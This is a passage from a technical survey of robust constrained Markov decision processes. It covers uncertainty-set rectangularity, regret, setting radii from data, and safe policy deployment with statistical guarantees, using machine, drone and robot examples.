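A rectangular set can be too pessimistic even when its radius is right. Suppose the drone in the earlier wind example earns a reward of 1 for each leg it flies, incurs a cost of 1 for each headwind, chooses north or south by coin flip, and can hover at no cost. Whichever way the wind blows, it meets a headwind on half of its legs on average. With a cost budget of 2.5 at $\gamma=0.9$, it can fly half the time and earn 5. The (s,a)-rectangular set allows a headwind probability of 0.8 in both directions at once, which lowers the reward to 3.1.

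Having rows share a few uncertain factors, as in an r-rectangular set, often does not reduce pessimism. Grand-Clément proves that if the cost of a step depends only on the state and action, the worst case over an r-rectangular set equals the worst case over the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it. The most harmful version of a factor is the one that leads to the highest future cost. This version is the same for every row that uses the factor, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it separately for each row. A factored set can still be less pessimistic than a generic ball around every row, but only because its factors are narrower.

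This result does not apply to the drone because its cost depends on the wind it meets, which is part of the next state. In such cases the link between rows does help, but computing the worst case is NP-hard even with a single factor. Grand-Clément proved this by showing that a fast method would also find the largest group of mutually connected vertices in any graph.

Another remedy is to limit how often the environment can depart from the nominal model. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the adversary can make it do so at most $k$ times in a run. Suppose the adversary can double the machine's fault rate on $k$ fast steps. It will choose the earliest ones, because later costs are discounted. A policy that runs fast with a constant probability can then earn a reward of 4.1 for $k=1$ and 3.1 for $k=3$, compared with 2.5 when the fault rate can double on every fast step. This model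 suits gusts or brief sensor faults, but it doesn't protect against wear, which affects every step.

k-rectangular sets generalise the idea to runs of fixed length in which each state occurs at most once. As the run proceeds, the agent learns which transition probabilities applied in the states it has passed. What remains possible for the rest of the run must then be one of at most $k$ sets. The agent records which one, and the problem becomes an ordinary rectangular one with at most $k$ times as many states. For a list of ten whole models, however, $k$ can be as high as 1,023, one for each non-empty group of models still in play. The method also assumes that the agent sees the transition probabilities themselves, whereas a real agent usually sees only the state it lands in.

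Limiting the total error, as Chow and colleagues do for uncertain costs, works similarly. It nearly doubled the cleaning robot's reward in an earlier example. The limit is reasonable if errors are unrelated, but a single miscalibrated sensor could make all the cost estimates wrong together.

These links between rows have no effect if the adversary can choose a new model at every step after seeing the state and the action. Grand-Clément shows that the worst case for a policy without memory is then the same as the worst case over the enclosing (s,a)-rectangular set. A designer who relies on the links is therefore assuming that the environment stays fixed during a run, or at least that it doesn't respond to what the agent does.

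### Softening the worst case

Taking separate worst cases for reward and cost can lead to an overly cautious choice among the feasible policies. For the delivery robot with three routes, optimizing the worst-case reward led to route B. Making only the cost robust led to route A, but without any assurance about reward.

One compromise is to choose the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between a policy's reward in a given model and the best reward any policy could earn there. Route A earns 2 in wet weather, 3 less than the best route, and route B earns 6 in dry weather, 4 less than the best. Route C is never more than 1 below the best, so it has the lowest worst-case regret, but its guaranteed reward is 4, compared with 5 for route B.

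In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) go further and prepare several policies, so that at least one suits the real model, whichever it is. In their example, an actuator has an unknown slip between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared distance between the slip and the chosen calibration. A single calibration of 1/2 has a worst-case regret of 1/4. Three calibrations of 0, 1/2 and 1 reduce it to 1/16, and five evenly spaced from 0 to 1 reduce it to 1/64.

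These figures assume that the system has already identified which calibration to use. Checking the regret of one policy is coNP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets, where its worst-case reward is easy to compute. None of this work includes a cost limit. If one applies, every policy in the portfolio has to meet it under every model that is still plausible.

The cost limit can be softened too, by letting the adversary choose any model but charging it for the distance from the nominal one. Grand-Clément calls this a soft-robust problem, a term that other researchers use for averages over models. With a charge of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence, a step on the fast setting counts as

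$$\beta\log\big(0.95+0.05\,e^{1/\beta}\big),$$

which is 0.082 at $\beta=1$. The machine can then earn 3.0. If the real fault rate is 0.10, its cost is 0.30, which is over the budget of 0.25. But the overrun can never exceed $\beta$ times the divergence added up over the fast steps, which here is 0.06. The designer gives up a strict limit inside a set and gets a bound on the overrun that holds for every model, growing with the distance from the nominal one.

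### Setting the radius from data

Suppose an engineer logs $n$ fast steps on the machine, and 5% of them have faults. A standard tool, Hoeffding's inequality, says that with 95% confidence the true rate is at most

$$0.05+\sqrt{\frac{\log 20}{2n}}.$$

An exact binomial bound uses the fact that rare faults vary less than common ones. The bound is the highest fault rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing as few faults as were observed, or fewer.

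| Logged fast steps | Hoeffding bound | Reward | Exact bound | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.172 | 1.5 | 0.102 | 2.4 |
| 600 | 0.100 | 2.5 | 0.067 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.062 | 4.0 | 0.054 | 4.7 |

With 600 steps, a better formula raises reward by 1.2 without any new data, so some of the conservatism comes from loose statistics rather than the environment.

Rows with many possible next states need far more data. In the earlier example with 10 states and 2 actions, 100 samples per row gave a total variation radius of 0.25. Under the same formula, a radius of 0.01 takes about 65,000 samples per row.

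Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that an uncertainty set doesn't have to be a confidence region. A confidence region must contain the whole row of transition probabilities, but the designer only needs the worst-case value to be no better than the true value. For a single fixed estimate of future cost, 100 samples bound the expected future cost to within 0.12 of its range, about half of what the ball of radius 0.25 allows. This bound is hard to use because the future cost depends on the policy, which the designer chooses using the same data. Petrik and Russell use Bayesian inference to optimise the size and position of the set, and report better policies with the same guarantee.

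A Bayesian set can also use earlier knowledge. With a uniform prior, the machine could earn a reward of 1.9 at 95% confidence after 20 fault-free steps. If records from similar machines justify a prior equivalent to another 18 fault-free steps, the upper bound on the fault rate falls from 0.133 to 0.074 and the reward rises to 3.4. The guarantee then depends on those machines being similar enough to justify the prior.

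When data is scarce, the range usually comes from an expert. Chow and colleagues observe that engineers can often say how large an error could be even when they can't give it a probability distribution. If a manufacturer states that the fault rate stays below 0.08, the machine can earn 3.1. The manufacturer's bound has no confidence level, so it makes sense to check the finished policy at fault rates somewhat above 0.08.

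### Calibrating and scheduling the radius

A designer can also test candidate radii against outcomes. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) does this for single decisions. It re-solves the problem for each candidate radius and checks how often the robust prediction covers the result on test batches. If no candidate reaches the target share, it keeps doubling the largest radius until one does. Picking the radius with the lowest average loss on test data suits a cost limit poorly, because it would accept a radius whose predictions are too low half the time.

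*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict the radius, using a high quantile of past forecast errors. At the 95% quantile, the training loss for a radius that is too small is 19 times the loss for one that is too large by the same amount. The method then fine-tunes the radius to improve the decisions, which can undo some of the calibration. Neither method handles sequential decisions. To use such a test for a cost limit, a designer would need to run each candidate policy in several real or independently built environments.

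A designer can also introduce a large radius gradually, for the same reason that Bossens starts his adversary at the nominal model. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) starts with a small KL radius and increases it as the agent improves. It uses the quantity $\beta^*$, which the KL formula already computes in each backup and which measures how fast the worst case gets worse as the radius grows. For the machine at a KL radius of 0.021, $\beta^*$ is about 1.3, so another 0.001 of radius raises the worst-case fault rate by 0.0013 and lowers the reward by about 0.03, whereas the first 0.001 of radius lowers it by 0.83.

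Their update rule raises the radius while the price is low and slows down when it is high. They report an average of 24.1% more return under perturbations than non-robust training and fixed or hand-made schedules, in tasks without a cost limit. The designer still has to choose the final radius $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$, and the rule as derived doesn't quite reach it. It settles where

$$\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{target}}-\frac{\gamma}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}\,\mathbb{E}[\beta^*],$$

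where $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull towards the target. With a weak pull and a long horizon, the shortfall can be large. In a problem with a cost limit, the agent would then have trained against a smaller set than the designer intended, so the designer should finish training at the full radius.

*Fuz-RL* (2026) brings several radii into the robust constrained problem itself, by dividing the uncertainty set into levels with increasing thresholds.

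### Shrinking the set after deployment

Once the machine is running, data from its log can replace the assumptions. Data on the fast setting accumulates slowly because a cautious policy rarely uses it, and a policy that always runs safe provides none. With 100 logged fast steps, the machine runs fast in 24% of steps, so it takes about 2,050 more steps to reach 600 logged fast steps and a reward of 3.7.

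Recomputing the bound after every batch and switching policies as soon as it looks good enough also breaks the 95% guarantee, because each look is another chance to be wrong. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, solve this with a test that stays valid however often the designer looks. Their method, Dejavu, needs a policy that already operates safely, and works as follows:

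1. Train a candidate policy in simulation, starting from the current one, and freeze it.
2. Take runs that the current policy recorded in the real environment. Reweight each step's cost by how much more or less likely the candidate was to take the actions up to that point. The average of these reweighted totals estimates the candidate's real cost before it has acted at all.
3. Compute an upper bound on that cost, and add the most that could be incurred after the recorded runs end.
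4. Deploy the candidate if the total is within the budget. Otherwise, collect more runs or refuse it.

The upper bound comes from a betting argument. Suppose costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a gambler tests whether the average cost could be as high as $m$ by betting that each run will cost less than $m$. A cost of $Y$ multiplies the gambler's capital by $1+\lambda(m-Y)$, where the stake $\lambda$ depends only on earlier runs. If the true average is $m$, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. The designer can therefore rule out $m$ if the capital reaches that level. With $m=0.1$ and a stake of 0.5, it does so after 62 runs in a row with zero cost.

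Each test also uses up part of a fixed probability of error. The basic schedule gives the first test half of it, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, with the shares adding up to 1 over infinitely many tests. Dejavu adjusts the schedule so that a passed test's share goes to later tests. The chance that any policy it ever deploys breaks the limit therefore stays below the chosen level. A bad simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it produces worse candidates, so more real data is needed.

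Reweighting limits how much the policy can change in each promotion. The machine's runs have to be at least 36 steps long to leave any of the 0.25 budget after the allowance for unrecorded steps. If the current policy runs fast 25% of the time and the candidate 50%, each fast step doubles the weight, and 36 of them would multiply it by 69 billion. Dejavu cuts off weights above a maximum, but this hides cost and makes the test unsafe if it happens often. The designer can check for this because the average weight should be 1. With a maximum of 10 and runs of 50 steps, a single test at the 5% level takes about 1,500 runs even if no fault ever occurs. Moving in steps of 20%, the machine needs four promotions to get from 25% fast running to nearly 50%.

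*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) handles the risk during the run instead. Its algorithm tracks the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of the further cost a known safe policy would incur, and it switches to that policy when the budget requires it. With a chosen probability, the cost stays within budget in every episode. The set of policies the agent can safely try grows as it learns.

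Robust training works well with these methods. A wide set gives the cautious first policy that Dejavu needs but can't supply, and real data then replaces the parts of the set that turn out to be too pessimistic. The exception is when the environment drifts, because Dejavu treats it as fixed and can use runs from before a part wore out to certify a policy that is no longer safe. A robust limit still holds in that case if the wear stays inside the set.

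### Worst case or average case

Critics of worst-case design say that it depends entirely on the least favourable model, even if that model is very unlikely. Engelen and colleagues add that a few observations may rule the model out. The radius of the uncertainty set is often a guess, and the resulting caution lowers every system's reward every day. In Queeney and Benosman's tests, domain randomisation over the right quantity earned more reward than any robust method and was almost as safe.

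Defenders of robustness reply that a cost limit must hold for the particular system in use. In the fleet of good and poor machines described earlier, limiting only the average cost left the poor machines 60% over their limit. Averaging also requires a probability for each model, and it did poorly when the designer had randomised the wrong quantity. Robustness does not always reduce reward, either. When Mankowitz and colleagues altered the physics, their robust agents earned more reward than the non-robust ones.

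Part of the disagreement is about whether exceeding the cost limit can be traded against reward. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the machine's fault rate doubles to 0.10. A policy that ignores this possibility earns 2.5 more reward than the robust policy, but exceeds the limit by 0.25 if the rate doubles, or by 0.025 on average. The robust policy is better only if a unit of excess cost matters more than 100 units of reward. For a jammed conveyor, an operator can work out that exchange rate and may well prefer to use the average. For an injury, few operators could defend any rate, and a limit on the worst case is easier to justify, provided the uncertainty set reflects evidence about the system. The case for a worst-case objective is weaker for the reward itself, because a bad outcome only lowers earnings.
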